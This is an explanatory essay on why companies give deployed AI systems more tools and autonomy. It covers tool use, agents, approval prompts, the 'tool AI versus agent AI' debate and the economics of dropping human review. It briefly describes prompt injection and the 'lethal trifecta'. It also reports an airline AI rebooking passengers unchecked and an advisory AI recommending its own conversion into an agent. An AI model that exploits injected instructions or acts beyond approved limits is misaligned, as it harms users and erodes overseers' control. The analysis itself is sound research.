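# Commercial pressure to give released AI systems more tools and autonomy

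## What it means to give a released AI model tools and autonomy

A large language model is a program that has learned from a great deal of text and produces text in reply to what it receives. Since 2023, the companies that sell these models have connected them to browsers, code interpreters, payment services and other software, and have let them work longer before a person looks at the result. They often did this after release, launching a model or feature with limits on what it could do and lifting some of them later. One argument in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, is that the limits set at launch will not last because systems that act are worth more to customers than systems that only advise.

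Tools and autonomy affect safety because the harm a system can do depends partly on the options people give it. A model with poor judgement about payments cannot itself move money until someone connects it to an account.

### From text to action

OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023), the post that announced the chatbot's first outside connections, says that language models out of the box can only "emit text", and that following any instructions in that text takes "another process". For example, a model can write flawless instructions for booking a flight, but the flight isn't booked until someone or something else carries them out.

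A tool is software outside the model, such as a browser, a code interpreter or a payment service, that the model can call. In a tool call, the model writes a structured request, and other software carries it out and returns the result.

Suppose the developer of a travel app has built a tool for searching flights. The developer writes a short entry for it, with a name, a sentence on what the tool does, and a list of the inputs it needs (origin, destination and date). When a traveller types that she has to be in New York on Friday, the app sends her message to the model together with the tool's entry. The model replies with a request containing the tool's name and the three inputs, then stops. The app uses the request to query a fare database and adds the fares to the conversation. It then sends the whole conversation back to the model, which can now write an answer using real prices. Anthropic's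 *How tool use works* describes this same process. The model never runs anything itself, and it receives only the tool's description and result, not its code.

A tool can return an error in response to a model's request. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024 for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data, sets a common format for these exchanges. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2025) includes a sample error message for a departure date that is invalid because it must be in the future. The app passes the message back to the model, which can write a second request with a corrected date.

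That second request turns the exchange into a loop. As long as the model's replies contain tool calls, the app runs the tools and returns the results. It stops when the model writes a final answer or reaches some limit. An agent is an AI system that pursues a task by choosing and taking actions through tools over several steps. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* describes most agents as little more than this loop. It distinguishes them from workflows, in which a programmer fixes the order of the steps beforehand. A travel workflow might always search and then summarise, whereas an AI travel agent's next step could be another search, a look at trains or a purchase, depending on the model's output.

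*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) surveyed the research and found no standard definition of "agent". Researchers apply the term to systems that only call a tool, systems that pursue a goal over many steps, and systems that adapt over time. Any figure for how many companies "use agents" is therefore imprecise too.

### Four settings that move separately

Engineers have long graded automation on a single scale. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces this practice from Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels for remotely operating undersea machines to the levels now used for self-driving cars. A single scale leaves out too much for a language model with tools, because a provider can separately set what the system can read, what it can change, which actions need approval, and how long it runs. The first two depend on the tools, and the last two make up the system's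 autonomy, meaning how much it may do, and for how long, before a person must approve or is likely to check.

A travel assistant shows all four.

| The assistant | Can read | Can change | Needs approval for | Runs for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests flights | The traveller's message | Nothing | Nothing; she books for herself | One reply |
| Searches live prices | Also current fares | Nothing | Nothing | A few searches |
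| Books after a click | Also her passport and card details | Can buy a ticket | Each purchase | Until the purchase |
| Rebooks unasked | Also flight status and her calendar | Can cancel and replace tickets | Nothing | Until the trip ends |

Each row widens more than one setting, but the settings can vary independently. An assistant that watches fares for six months and can only send an alert runs for a long time but changes almost nothing. Another might have a much larger effect within ten seconds of the traveller's first message by buying a ticket without checking with her. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes an agent that has high autonomy even though its only tool is a calculator, because it works through calculations all day unsupervised. The paper treats autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability: a very capable agent that must consult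 its user before every action has little autonomy. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (Stein, Cihon and colleagues) makes a similar distinction, scoring the code that runs an agent for its impact and for the oversight it allows.

Even permission to read exposes the system to prompt injection, an attack in which text that the system reads, such as a web page, contains instructions meant to redirect it. The traveller's request and a hotel's web page both reach the model as text, and the model cannot reliably tell her instructions from an attacker's. The possible damage depends on the other settings. A post on the protocol's blog, Model Context Protocol (2026), discusses the "lethal trifecta" described by the programmer Simon Willison: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. Researchers have demonstrated the attack with a malicious calendar entry,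 a calendar tool and a tool that runs code. The risk of adding a tool for searching email therefore depends on the tools it is combined with, and a provider that reviews each new tool on its own can miss the risk that the combination creates.

An AI system's possible effects range from none to changes no one can undo. Providers often limit these effects by running the system in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep a program's actions from affecting anything outside it. Irreversible actions seem to be rare so far. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled 998,481 tool calls by the company's customers and classified 0.8 percent as irreversible, such as sending an email to a client. The company's own model did the classifying, without information about the calls' later effects.

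An approval prompt is a request that a person allow a particular action before the system takes it. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the sandbox mode determines where the agent can write and whether it can reach the network, while a separate approval policy determines when it must stop and ask for approval, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. A developer can let Codex read files without any prompts, or let it edit files in one folder but require a prompt before it uses the network. One setting, which OpenAI advises against, removes both the sandbox and the prompts. The MCP specification recommends that a person always be able to deny a tool call, but it leaves the design to whoever builds the application.

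Customers seem to start caring about approval when money is involved. Andrew Jordan, chief technology officer of the travel technology company Travelport, said in *Seeking Value* (Mills, 2026) that once people commit their money "that trust bar just suddenly raises quite significantly". The interview is part of a series presented by Cognizant, a consultancy that works with Travelport. *Airline's AI rebooks passengers without asking* (Gatemand, 2026) describes a case like the one in the table's last row, except that the airline granted the autonomy, not the passengers. It reports that American Airlines' system was moving passengers off flights they could still have made, with no human checking its work. A traveller's own consent is not always enough either, since United Airlines has banned AI agents from booking on customers' behalf, according to *The Right and Wrong Way to Use AI Agents*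 (Stoltz, 2026).

### Adding a tool and training a model to act

A provider can let an assistant do more without retraining the model. When a user switched on one of the 2023 plugins, OpenAI placed the plugin's documentation in the conversation, and the model used that description to write its requests. The numbers inside the model, which are set during training, did not change. A travel company whose assistant already searches fares could let it buy tickets too by writing one more tool and a description of it.

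OpenAI trained its *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) to use the buttons, menus and text fields that people see on a screen. It did this by combining an existing model's vision with reinforcement learning, a method that strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. The resulting skill is known as computer use, which means operating ordinary software through screenshots, mouse movements and typing. Software takes a screenshot, the model writes the next click or keystroke, the software performs it, and another screenshot follows. Because the agent can use an airline's website, no one has to build a special connection to each airline. At its release, the model completed 38.1 percent of the tasks in OSWorld, a test of work across a whole operating system, compared with 22.0 percent for the previous best system and 72.4 percent for people.

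OpenAI also trained this model to seek confirmation before steps such as submitting an order. This check depends on the model's behaviour, while the Codex sandbox applies whatever text the model produces. The check is therefore probably weaker against prompt injection, which targets that behaviour.

The two routes overlap in practice. For common jobs such as editing files and running commands, Anthropic publishes standard tool formats and has trained its models on thousands of successful runs that used them, so the models handle those tools more reliably than custom equivalents. A "new tool" may therefore depend on months of training. The difference matters when explaining why a company lifted a limit. If it gives an unchanged model a new power, an improvement in the model cannot explain the timing. If the power comes with a model trained for it, technical progress is the obvious candidate,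 although someone still had to decide that the skill was worth training.

### Where advice ends

An advisory system gives information or recommendations and leaves every action to a person. Older texts, including Holden Karnofsky's, call this "tool AI", but the term doesn't refer to the tools a model calls. A language model only outputs text, so whether a system is advisory depends on what happens to that text afterwards. Two cases are hard to classify this way.

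An advisory system can be powerful. Drivers can ignore a navigation app, so by the definition it advises. Yet most follow its directions without thinking, and a change in its routing can shift traffic across a city almost as surely as if it steered the cars. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) calls this a "mediated" environment, in which a system affects the world only through people who interpret its output and act on it. The paper's scoring ranks a system with intermediate influence through people level with one that has constrained influence but acts on the physical world directly. A driver can catch errors visible from her seat, such as a route down a flooded road, but she can't tell that the app has sent four hundred other cars down the same side street.

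The second case builds on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's contrast between an AI financial adviser that can only recommend trades and one that executes them. Suppose a firm buys the adviser and then writes a short script that reads each recommendation and places the order. The model's output is the same and the provider has added nothing, but the system as a whole now executes trades, with no person deciding whether to act on each recommendation. Nambi Palanivelu of Cognizant told Mills that AI can reason and recommend but "the system of record has to commit". That is true of every booking and every trade, but the order to commit can come from either a person or a script.

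A workable test is whether someone makes a decision between the output and its effect, with enough time and information to refuse. Route directions narrowly pass this test, while the scripted trade fails. A booking that waits for the traveller's click passes at first, but may fail later if she stops reading what she approves.

### Telling commercial pressure from technical progress

Commercial pressure is the influence that revenue, customer demand and the fear of losing business to rivals have on a provider's decisions. The competing explanation is that models became better at using tools, so companies let them use more. Tools and autonomy would grow over the years under either explanation, so the growth alone does not favour one over the other.

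A company's decision is stronger evidence of commercial pressure when technical progress doesn't readily explain it, as when the company gives an unchanged model a new power or lifts a limit while admitting that the problem behind it remains unsolved. Internal documents, lost contracts and prices would be better evidence than launch dates, because rivals draw on the same research and may be ready at the same moment. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) describes OpenAI and its competitors as in "a fierce race to win market share" and cites agent launches and prototypes that came within a few months of one another. That timing fits a race, but it also fits a technique that matured at every company at once. A limit lifted just after a measured jump in reliability would be evidence against commercial pressure, as would a limit that stayed in place for years while customers offered to pay for its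 removal.

Companies' statements about both demand and restraint should be read with some skepticism. When OpenAI announced plugins, it wrote that users had been asking for them since ChatGPT came out. This is evidence of demand, but OpenAI had good reason to mention it in a launch post. The company also kept its code sandbox off the internet and conceded that this made the product less useful.

A study by Anthropic shows one way to separate the causes of growing autonomy. The company's researchers measured how long its coding agent, Claude Code, works before it stops. The median was about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. If better models were the only cause, the time should have jumped at each release, but it rose smoothly. The researchers concluded that existing models could handle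 more autonomy than they exercised. They suggest that users' growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements also contributed. But users may come to trust a product without competition forcing its provider to act, so the study doesn't show that commercial pressure was a cause.

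## The argument that AI which only advises will be turned into AI that acts

The argument developed in 2011 and 2012 from a disagreement over whether advanced AI would need to act at all. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was assessing the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that worked on the dangers of machines more intelligent than people. Its researchers usually pictured such a machine as an agent with goals. Karnofsky thought they were neglecting a safer design, an AI that would only give advice, as Google Maps does.

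### An adviser modelled on Google Maps

Google Maps scores several routes by distance and likely traffic, displays the best one, and leaves the driving to the user. Karnofsky (2012), in the text reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, generalised this into a two-step program. It first calculates which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a fixed data set D. In what he called "tool mode", it then summarises the calculation for a person, including what A would probably lead to and which other actions score well. In agent mode, it executes A instead. The calculation is the same in both modes, so a programmer who can separate the steps can leave out the instruction to execute. Karnofsky believed that this was possible with nearly all existing software and should be the default expectation for advanced AI. He saw no reason to expect deception from a system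 in tool mode, since neither of its steps includes an instruction to increase P.

In *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011), Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, wrote that a system that only answers questions was inherently unstable, because someone could connect a trivial "master" program that repeatedly asks it for the best action and then takes that action. Today's agents run on a similar loop. Karnofsky conceded that adding such a program would probably be trivial, but he doubted that anyone sensible would want to. Hooking your car up to Google Maps, he wrote, is "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person". Self-driving cars have proved difficult to build, as he expected, but companies have been tempted enough to spend many years and a great deal of money on them.

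Tallinn also suggested that if several groups had such systems, competition would put each under enormous pressure to cut the time its system spent waiting for a human. Karnofsky agreed but thought this hardly mattered, since the first reckless owner of such a powerful machine would probably win outright. In 2012 he added that a programmer who released an agent to outrace rivals would be ignoring conventional wisdom about safety, and that the remedy was security measures to stop such launches. Karnofsky was picturing a single decisive project, whereas a company selling software to the public has more ordinary reasons to let it act, such as saving customers a click.

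Even Karnofsky's proposal allowed for more autonomy over time. An advisory system might need more data, and he suggested that people could let it skip particular steps of human review once those steps were clearly working as intended.

In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2012), a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, disputed the idea that software naturally gives advice. He pointed out that a computer reallocates its memory without asking, and a car adjusts its fuel mix without first suggesting it to the driver. People overlook these programs because they mostly notice software that talks to them. He wrote that human advice is usually "either too costly or doesn't provide enough benefit". He also questioned the value of a person's approval. If a chess program's reason for a move is a search through billions of positions, the person has to take the answer on faith. But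 most of Yudkowsky's examples are programs built for one job, which makes them weaker evidence about a general assistant with access to a bank account.

### Advice to stop being an adviser

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued in *Tools want to become agents* that an advisory AI's own advice could lead people to turn it into an agent. He supposes that people ask the system for the best realistic plan to reach some goal with the resources they control. Those resources include the system itself, which may be the cleverest thing they own, so for almost any goal the best plan is to turn it into an agent with that goal. The plan might do this less directly, through a complicated scheme that has this side effect or an arrangement in which people consult the system often and always follow its recommendations.

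Commenters on the post objected that an adviser does what its user asks and then stops. Someone who asks Google Maps for the way to Tunbridge Wells doesn't get directions to Timbuktu. Armstrong answered that telling a system to suggest a plan and stop doesn't limit what the plan contains. Each side seems right about a different kind of system. Google Maps searches only over routes, so it can't suggest that someone connect it to the car. Armstrong's argument applies only if the system searches widely enough to count itself among the available resources, and if people follow the plan it produces.

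A language model can at least write such a plan. If a travel company asked a chatbot how to cut the cost of rebooking stranded passengers, the chatbot might well suggest that the company connect it to the booking system. That could be sound advice with no hidden motive. One commenter asked how to keep people from making an adviser more of an agent when each small addition seems like a good idea at the time. This worry is closer to the commercial argument than Armstrong's own, because it depends on people's reasonable decisions and assumes nothing about the machine's plans.

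### Why agents might win

In the 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen shifted attention to what people buy. Branwen claimed that agents have an economic advantage over advisers and that acting also makes a system more intelligent.

The economic claim starts from the fact that the slowest step limits the speed of any process. If a person accounts for half the delay in a trading algorithm's decisions, the algorithm can never run more than twice as fast, however much the rest improves. Whether that delay does more harm than the errors a person would catch depends on the task. Gwern argues that the delay becomes harder to justify as the AI improves, and the essay's best example is "advanced chess", in which people play with a computer's help. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players picked among moves that several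 programs suggested. By around 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes, even slips of the mouse, increasingly decided games, and people's contribution has since shrunk largely to preparing openings. Chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, so people could see when they were making the results worse, which would take much longer to notice in most office work.

Gwern adds that advice is usually a substitute for what the buyer wants. Drivers, for example, want to reach their destination, and directions only help them get there. Gwern concedes that laws, unusual situations and fears of rare disasters or failures across many systems at once may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but maintains that "the pressure will always be there". If the pressure can exist without having any effect, the argument is consistent with any level of adoption, so testing it requires more specific predictions.

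The claim about intelligence rests on the advantage of choosing what to learn from. Suppose a program has to find a cut-off between 0 and 1, and each example shows only whether one point lies above or below it. With randomly chosen points, the program needs on the order of 1/ε examples to locate the cut-off to within ε. If it can choose the points, it can halve the remaining interval each time and needs only about log₂(1/ε). For an error of one in a thousand, that is about ten examples instead of a thousand. Gwern cites a result of this form and gives many cases from machine learning. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, began by predicting moves from human games and became superhuman only by playing against itself, which let it explore positions absent from those games.

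Gwern also offers what the essay calls a "trivial proof" that agents are at least as good as advisers. An agent can always choose to do nothing but communicate. The set T of behaviours open to an adviser therefore lies inside the set A of behaviours open to an agent. If V(b) is how well behaviour b performs, then

max V(b) over A ≥ max V(b) over T.

The agent matches the adviser when acting doesn't help and can do better when it does. Gwern assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when to stop acting, and a long enough horizon for the benefits of exploring to outweigh the losses. Gwern also acknowledges that a reader might accept the proof and still think the two kinds of system are equally intelligent.

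The inequality compares the best behaviour in each set, but a buyer gets whatever behaviour the training produced. A contains much worse behaviours than T, such as wiring a company's savings to a fraudster. If V leaves out the harm from accidents, an agent can score higher and still be a worse purchase.

This claim also applies only partly to the limits on a released product. Much of what Gwern counts as action happens inside the model or during its training, including the choice of which parts of an input to process and which examples to study. A company could train a model that way and still sell it as an adviser, just as AlphaGo could display its recommended move and leave the player to decide. The claim supports giving a released system tools that fetch information or run calculations, since these can improve its advice, but it gives much less reason to connect the system to a payment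 account.

Gwern even suggests that Google Maps may be a "secret agent", because Google probably experiments on its users all the time to increase usage and advertising revenue, and learns from the routes they drive.

### Three reasons to expect planning systems

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made the case more cautiously in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He asks whether developers will have strong incentives to build capable systems that also have agentic planning and strategic awareness. A system with agentic planning uses models of the world to make and execute plans in pursuit of objectives. If it also has strategic awareness, those models represent reasonably accurately what gaining or keeping power would lead to.

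He expects such systems mainly because they would be useful. Selling a product or running an experiment involves predicting the results of different actions and choosing one action, often with little room for trial and error. Much of the work that people want to automate requires this ability.

Available techniques might also give developers a reason to build planners for tasks that don't require them. Many useful tasks have little training data, and the cheapest way to automate them could be to train one general planner and then adapt it. Carlsmith compares this to a market for tables in which the cheapest wood is flammable. Manufacturers have an incentive to make flammable tables even if customers don't care whether their tables are flammable, or would prefer that they weren't.

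Finally, planning could emerge as a by-product of making systems more sophisticated. Developers who optimise a system hard enough for a task such as predicting text might produce internal planning that they did not intend and cannot detect.

Carlsmith puts the most weight on usefulness, and says he would take substantial comfort from learning that planning systems had no unique advantage at the tasks people care about. The argument that planning will emerge as a by-product also depends partly on usefulness, since planning is more likely to emerge where it helps. The argument from techniques might no longer hold if researchers found a cheaper method, but customers would still want the work done. Usefulness is also most relevant to commercial pressure, because it explains why someone would pay for these systems.

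*Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page from the online companion to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, restates the argument with explicit commercial reasons. It says that AI companies are trying to make their systems agentic because it makes business sense, their users want it and their investors are excited about it.

### The argument in four premises

For products already on sale, the argument comes down to four premises:

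1. For many tasks, a system that acts is worth more to its buyer than one that only advises.
2. A developer can add tools and permissions after release quickly and cheaply.
3. A developer that holds back loses business.
4. Developers seldom restore a limit once they have lifted it.

The conclusion is that limits at release do not tell us what the system will later be able to do.

Yudkowsky, Gwern and Carlsmith all argue that action is valuable. Tallinn's "master" program is an early version of the claim that conversion takes little work, and his remark about rivals who cut waiting time anticipates the claim about lost business. The premise that developers seldom restore limits has the least support in these texts. The nearest thing to evidence is Gwern's account of American military drones. Gwern says the Pentagon insisted that it would keep a person in the decision, but by 2019 its papers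 had begun to discuss autonomous weapons that people would only audit afterwards. This is only one case of a limit being loosened, and the buyer had unusual needs.

The conclusion doesn't depend equally on all four premises. Even when a developer loses nothing by holding back, customers can turn its adviser into an agent by writing their own script, as in the earlier trading example. If developers often restored limits, the settings at launch would still be a poor guide to later ones, but there would be no reason to expect powers to accumulate. The premises also don't establish how long a launch limit lasts. A limit that reliably held for two years would be useful for a regulator to know about, even if it was eventually removed.

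### Objections to the argument

Carlsmith warns that people have a "quite poor" record of inferring how an AI system will have to do a task from how humans do it. In 2021 it was unclear whether the systems that wrote complex code or played the video game StarCraft planned at all, though someone might have expected these tasks to require high-level planning. Self-driving cars worked with little understanding of the wider world. Carlsmith also lists tasks, such as translation and classifying proteins, that don't seem to need agentic planning. The warning applies most strongly to predictions about what goes on inside a model. A customer who wants a flight booked doesn't care whether the system plans or follows a well-learned habit, and the system needs access to a booking service either way. But the warning also applies to the word "many" in the first premise, which people should check task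 by task.

It may also be possible to get the benefits of an agent from parts that are not agents. Carlsmith imagines a company that automates its chief executive's long-term planning with several systems. One generates plans, and another predicts their effect on earnings. A third predicts whether a panel of human judges would find a plan legal and ethical, and a fourth breaks the plan into tasks for further systems. None of these pursues the company's earnings by itself, but together they plan and act to increase them. The combined system is therefore still an agent, though dividing the work this way means a person could do one of the jobs, such as judging legality. Carlsmith thinks it plausible that efficiency will push people out of those jobs as the other parts speed up.

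K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, disagrees. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, describes a future of "comprehensive AI services", in which many systems each perform particular tasks, including developing new services. Agents would be one kind of product among others. In a talk at EA Global (2018), a conference of the effective altruism movement, he said that today's systems do what someone wants "in bounded time with bounded resources". A translation service, for example, finishes the document and stops. Drexler argues that general-purpose agents offer no compelling value beyond what such services provide, that effective human oversight is itself valuable, and that competition gives companies little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI.

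Carlsmith accepts that specialised systems have advantages. But people carry phones even though the best separate flashlights and cameras are better than the built-in ones, and a single assistant for email, scheduling and travel saves the trouble of coordinating three. A more basic reply is that bounded services can still act. A service that buys one plane ticket and stops fits both Drexler's description and the premise that action is worth more than advice. Drexler's objection is better understood as a limit on which decisions people will hand to AI. If he is right about strategic decisions, an airline might let AI rebook its passengers for years without ever letting it decide which routes to fly.

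The computer scientist Boaz Barak challenges the link between acting and intelligence. He estimates that 99.9 percent of the computing power used to train a model of GPT-4's generation goes into learning to predict text from a fixed body of data. A model could not learn on that scale by taking actions and waiting for rewards. He compares the resulting predictor to a forklift because it supplies most of the capability. A small amount of further training and instructions then turns it into a chatbot or a stock trader. Most of a system's intelligence can therefore come from a model that is not an agent, and some researchers propose building such models on purpose.

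This is a serious problem for Gwern's claim about intelligence, at least for models trained in that way. The proportion would shift if developers spent much more of their computing power on reinforcement learning. But Barak doesn't dispute the economic claim. He accepts that agents are useful, that people will build them, and that advisers alone might not bring the same economic benefits. His account also supports the premise that conversion is cheap, because a developer who already has the underlying model only needs to add a small layer to make it an agent.

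### More tools without long-term goals

The four premises concern what people let a system do. They don't imply that it has long-term goals or will seek power. Carlsmith's definition of agentic planning doesn't require long-term objectives or any particular opportunities to act in the world, so a system that only answers questions can qualify. He counts AlphaGo as a planner, although it models only the Go board. A system can also have a powerful tool without planning, as a short script that pays invoices on the first of the month does. Drexler adds that not every goal gives a system reason to pursue subgoals such as acquiring resources, and that systems with bounded goals can provide a comprehensive range of services.

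In Carlsmith's full argument that AI could cause a catastrophe, the incentive to build and deploy planning systems is only the second of six premises. Later premises hold that it will be much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but are still attractive to deploy, and that some of this power-seeking will permanently disempower humanity. In 2021 he estimated a probability of about 5 percent that all six premises would prove true by 2070, and in 2022 he raised it to more than 10 percent.

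Commercial demand might still encourage long-term goals. Carlsmith expects customers to want long tasks automated, such as running a factory, and thinks training on tasks with many steps is likely to produce systems with longer-term goals. *If Anyone Builds It* claims more broadly that AIs become more driven and more like agents as developers train them to be more effective. Counting the tools attached to a model can't test these claims, because they are about training.

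Limits on an AI system's options are still useful, whatever its goals. Carlsmith compares the system to a contractor. An employer who doesn't give the contractor access to the company's bank account doesn't have to rely as much on his honesty. But the limits have to get stronger as systems become more capable, since a contractor who was better at hacking might get into the account anyway.

### What would count against each premise

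If action is worth more than advice, buyers should pay more for a product that acts than for the same model giving advice, and they should keep using it after the novelty wears off. Announcements are weak evidence of this because they show what sellers hope for. *If Anyone Builds It* quotes a January 2025 post in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, predicted that AI agents might "join the workforce" that year, and notes that Microsoft devoted its 2025 developer conference to agents. The premise would be doubtful if customers had access to features that let the AI act and mostly ignored them. If they paid for agents in only one or two fields, such as programming, "many tasks" would be an overstatement.

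If adding tools is quick and cheap, developers should often add them to existing models within weeks or months of release, without retraining. The premise would be weaker if most new powers arrived only with models specially trained to use them, as OpenAI's computer use did, or if security work caused long delays. For example, a developer can write the connection to a payment service in a day but then need a year to make it safe enough to offer.

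If developers lose business by limiting their AI's tools and autonomy, customers should move from cautious developers to permissive ones. The premise would fail if a developer with tighter limits than its rivals grew just as fast, or if customers chose it because of those limits. Carlsmith notes that the risks of AI systems that plan might lead companies to concentrate on other kinds. A developer with no close rival might also lift limits because customers would pay more, which would suggest that customers value AI that acts without showing that competition mattered.

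If developers seldom restore limits, restorations should be rare and short. A feature that a company withdraws after an accident and brings back a month later fits this premise, but one that stays withdrawn for years counts against it. Several such long withdrawals among the major developers would make "seldom" hard to defend. A simple tally of lifted limits would exaggerate the growth in a system's powers when a developer replaces one kind of limit with another, for example by dropping approval prompts and adding a sandbox. Users can no longer refuse each action, but the system may be able to do less damage than before.

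## When it pays to let an AI system act without a person checking

The first premise of the argument is that, for many tasks, a system that acts is worth more to its buyer than one that only advises. Letting the system act saves time for the person who would otherwise approve each step, but the buyer bears the mistakes that person would have caught.

### The slowest step

Suppose a travel company's AI system takes five minutes to prepare a change to a booking, and an employee takes another five to check it. The company completes one change every ten minutes. If a new model prepares the change in 30 seconds, the whole job takes five and a half minutes and output rises by 82 percent. Even a model that worked instantly could only double output, because the employee would still need five minutes. This is Amdahl's law, the limit behind Gwern's trading example. If people account for a share f of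 the original time and the AI becomes s times faster, output rises by a factor of

1 / (f + (1 − f)/s),

which can never exceed 1/f.

Removing the human check would double the slow system's output. It would increase the fast system's output elevenfold, because each change would take 30 seconds instead of five and a half minutes.

The company can also get around the limit by hiring more people to check, or by having them look at one change in ten. Hiring doesn't help where the delay itself loses the business, as in high-frequency trading. Gwern argues that no firm in that market could stay profitable with many people between the algorithm and the trade, and cites the losses at the trading firm Knight Capital as an unsurprising result. When such a system goes wrong, people may not work out the problem before the losses mount. Speed therefore increases both the gain from dropping a check and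 the damage an error can do before anyone notices.

### The break-even rule

Let c be the cost of reviewing one action, including wages and delay. The system errs with probability p, the reviewer catches a share r of the errors, and each uncaught error costs L. Without review, the expected loss per action is p × L. With review, it is p × (1 − r) × L, plus the cost c. Review therefore pays only while

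p × r × L > c.

Say it costs the travel company $0.50 to have an employee check a change, the system gets 2 percent of changes wrong, the employee catches half of those errors, and each uncaught error costs $100. Each check saves 0.02 × 0.5 × $100 = $1.00 on average, so the company should keep checking. If a better model gets only 0.5 percent of changes wrong, each check saves $0.25 and the company should stop. Checking breaks even at an error rate of 1 percent.

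A company can remove the human check when it adopts a newer AI system and still serve its customers better than it did a year earlier. The new system without review lets through errors costing $0.50 per change, compared with $1.00 for the old system with review. Keeping the reviewer would have cut the errors further.

The answer also depends heavily on the size of the possible loss. If the same system can cancel a group booking at a cost of $10,000, checking that action saves $25 even at the lower error rate. The rule therefore supports dropping checks on small, reversible actions and keeping them on large ones, rather than removing every approval prompt at once.

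Reviewers also make mistakes. If the employee wrongly blocks 1 percent of correct changes, and each of those costs $20 in rework and complaints, review costs the company about 20 cents more per change. The check still pays when the AI's error rate is 2 percent. But as the AI improves, the reviewer has fewer errors to catch and more correct changes to block. Roughly the same thing happened to the grandmasters in advanced chess.

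The calculation is less reliable when errors are related. A software fault might repeat one mistake across thousands of bookings, and an employee who caught the first could stop the rest. An occasional check is therefore worth much more than it would be under the rule, so the company has a reason to keep checking a sample of bookings after it stops reviewing them all.

The company also has to know p. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, compare giving an AI system its objective to writing a contract, which can never cover every situation. The company therefore can't be sure what its system is optimising. A low error rate on ordinary bookings is weak evidence of how the system will handle an airline strike.

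### Losses that fall on other people

So far the company has borne the whole loss. Now suppose the error rate is 2 percent and outsiders, such as a hotel left with an empty room, bear 60 percent of each loss. The company counts only $40 of the $100, so the check saves it $0.40 and costs it $0.50. The company therefore drops the check, even though it is worth $1.00 to society. The company gains $0.10 per change, while outsiders lose $0.60.

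The company would now keep checking only if the system erred more than 2.5 percent of the time, whereas the check benefits society whenever the error rate is above 1 percent. Between those two rates, a company that calculates correctly will remove a check that benefits society. Liability law can narrow the gap by making the company pay for more of the damage. The gap may be wider for the AI provider, which earns more when customers use its system more and may pay little for the system's mistakes.

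Sometimes a firm profits when its AI system harms outsiders. Hadfield and Koh describe experiments in which separate pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level, and evidence that the same thing happened among German petrol stations after they began using algorithmic pricing in 2017. A reviewer who stopped this would reduce the station's profits, so the firm has no financial reason to pay for the review.

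Shared mistakes can also affect a whole market. When AI systems shop for millions of people, their errors should largely cancel out if they are independent. But Hadfield and Koh warn that if the systems share a bias towards certain sellers, prices may stop reflecting what people want, including people who never used an AI shopper.

### Reviewers who stop paying attention

The break-even rule assumes that a reviewer catches a fixed share of errors. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, give a reason to expect that share to fall as AI improves.

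In their economic model, an employer wants to choose the best project, and both an employee and an AI system can investigate the options. The AI succeeds with probability E and recommends the employer's favourite, which is worth B to the employer. The employee succeeds with probability e, which depends on effort, and prefers a project worth only αB to the employer, where α is at most 1. Whichever of them has authority makes the choice, but accepts the other's recommendation if its own search has failed. The employer's expected payoff is

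- EB + (1 − E)eαB if the AI decides
- eαB + (1 − e)EB if the employee decides.

When the AI decides, the employee's work matters only if the AI fails. A better AI therefore gives the employee less reason to try, and the employee may stop paying attention. A better AI also reduces effort when the employee decides, but by less.

In one simple case in the paper, the AI succeeds with probability E, and the employee's probability of success under AI authority is 1 − E. The employer gets B when the AI succeeds and αB when the employee does. If α is 0.8, the employer gets 0.8B without any AI, because the employee then always succeeds. An AI that succeeds half the time also cuts the employee's success rate to half, so the employer gets 0.5B + 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8B = 0.7B, which is less than without the AI. The employer benefits only if the AI succeeds more than 75 percent of the time. At 90 percent, the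 payoff is about 0.91B.

An employer might do best with an AI deliberately made less reliable than it could be, or with one whose suggestions the employee dislikes, because both keep the employee working. Once the AI is nearly perfect, the employer should let it decide. The employer gains most from giving the AI authority when the AI is strong or when the employee's preferences differ sharply from the employer's. The employee loses by giving up authority, because when the employee's and the AI's searches both succeed, the AI picks the employer's favourite.

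The employee in this model looks for options independently and doesn't inspect the AI's choice, so the model is only a rough guide to approval prompts. But a reviewer who almost never finds an error has a similar reason to stop looking. If the travel company's error rate falls to 0.5 percent and its employee then catches only a fifth of the errors, the check saves 10 cents instead of 25. The case for removing the check is then stronger partly because the employee catches fewer of the errors that remain. A company could instead keep the reviewer and make review easier or reward people for the errors they find.

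### Small error rates over long tasks

The main objection to letting agents work unchecked is that small errors compound. If an agent gets each step right 99 percent of the time and errors are independent, its chance of getting every step right is about 37 percent over 100 steps (0.99¹⁰⁰) and about 13 percent over 200. An error rate low enough to justify dropping the check on a single action may be far too high for a long task.

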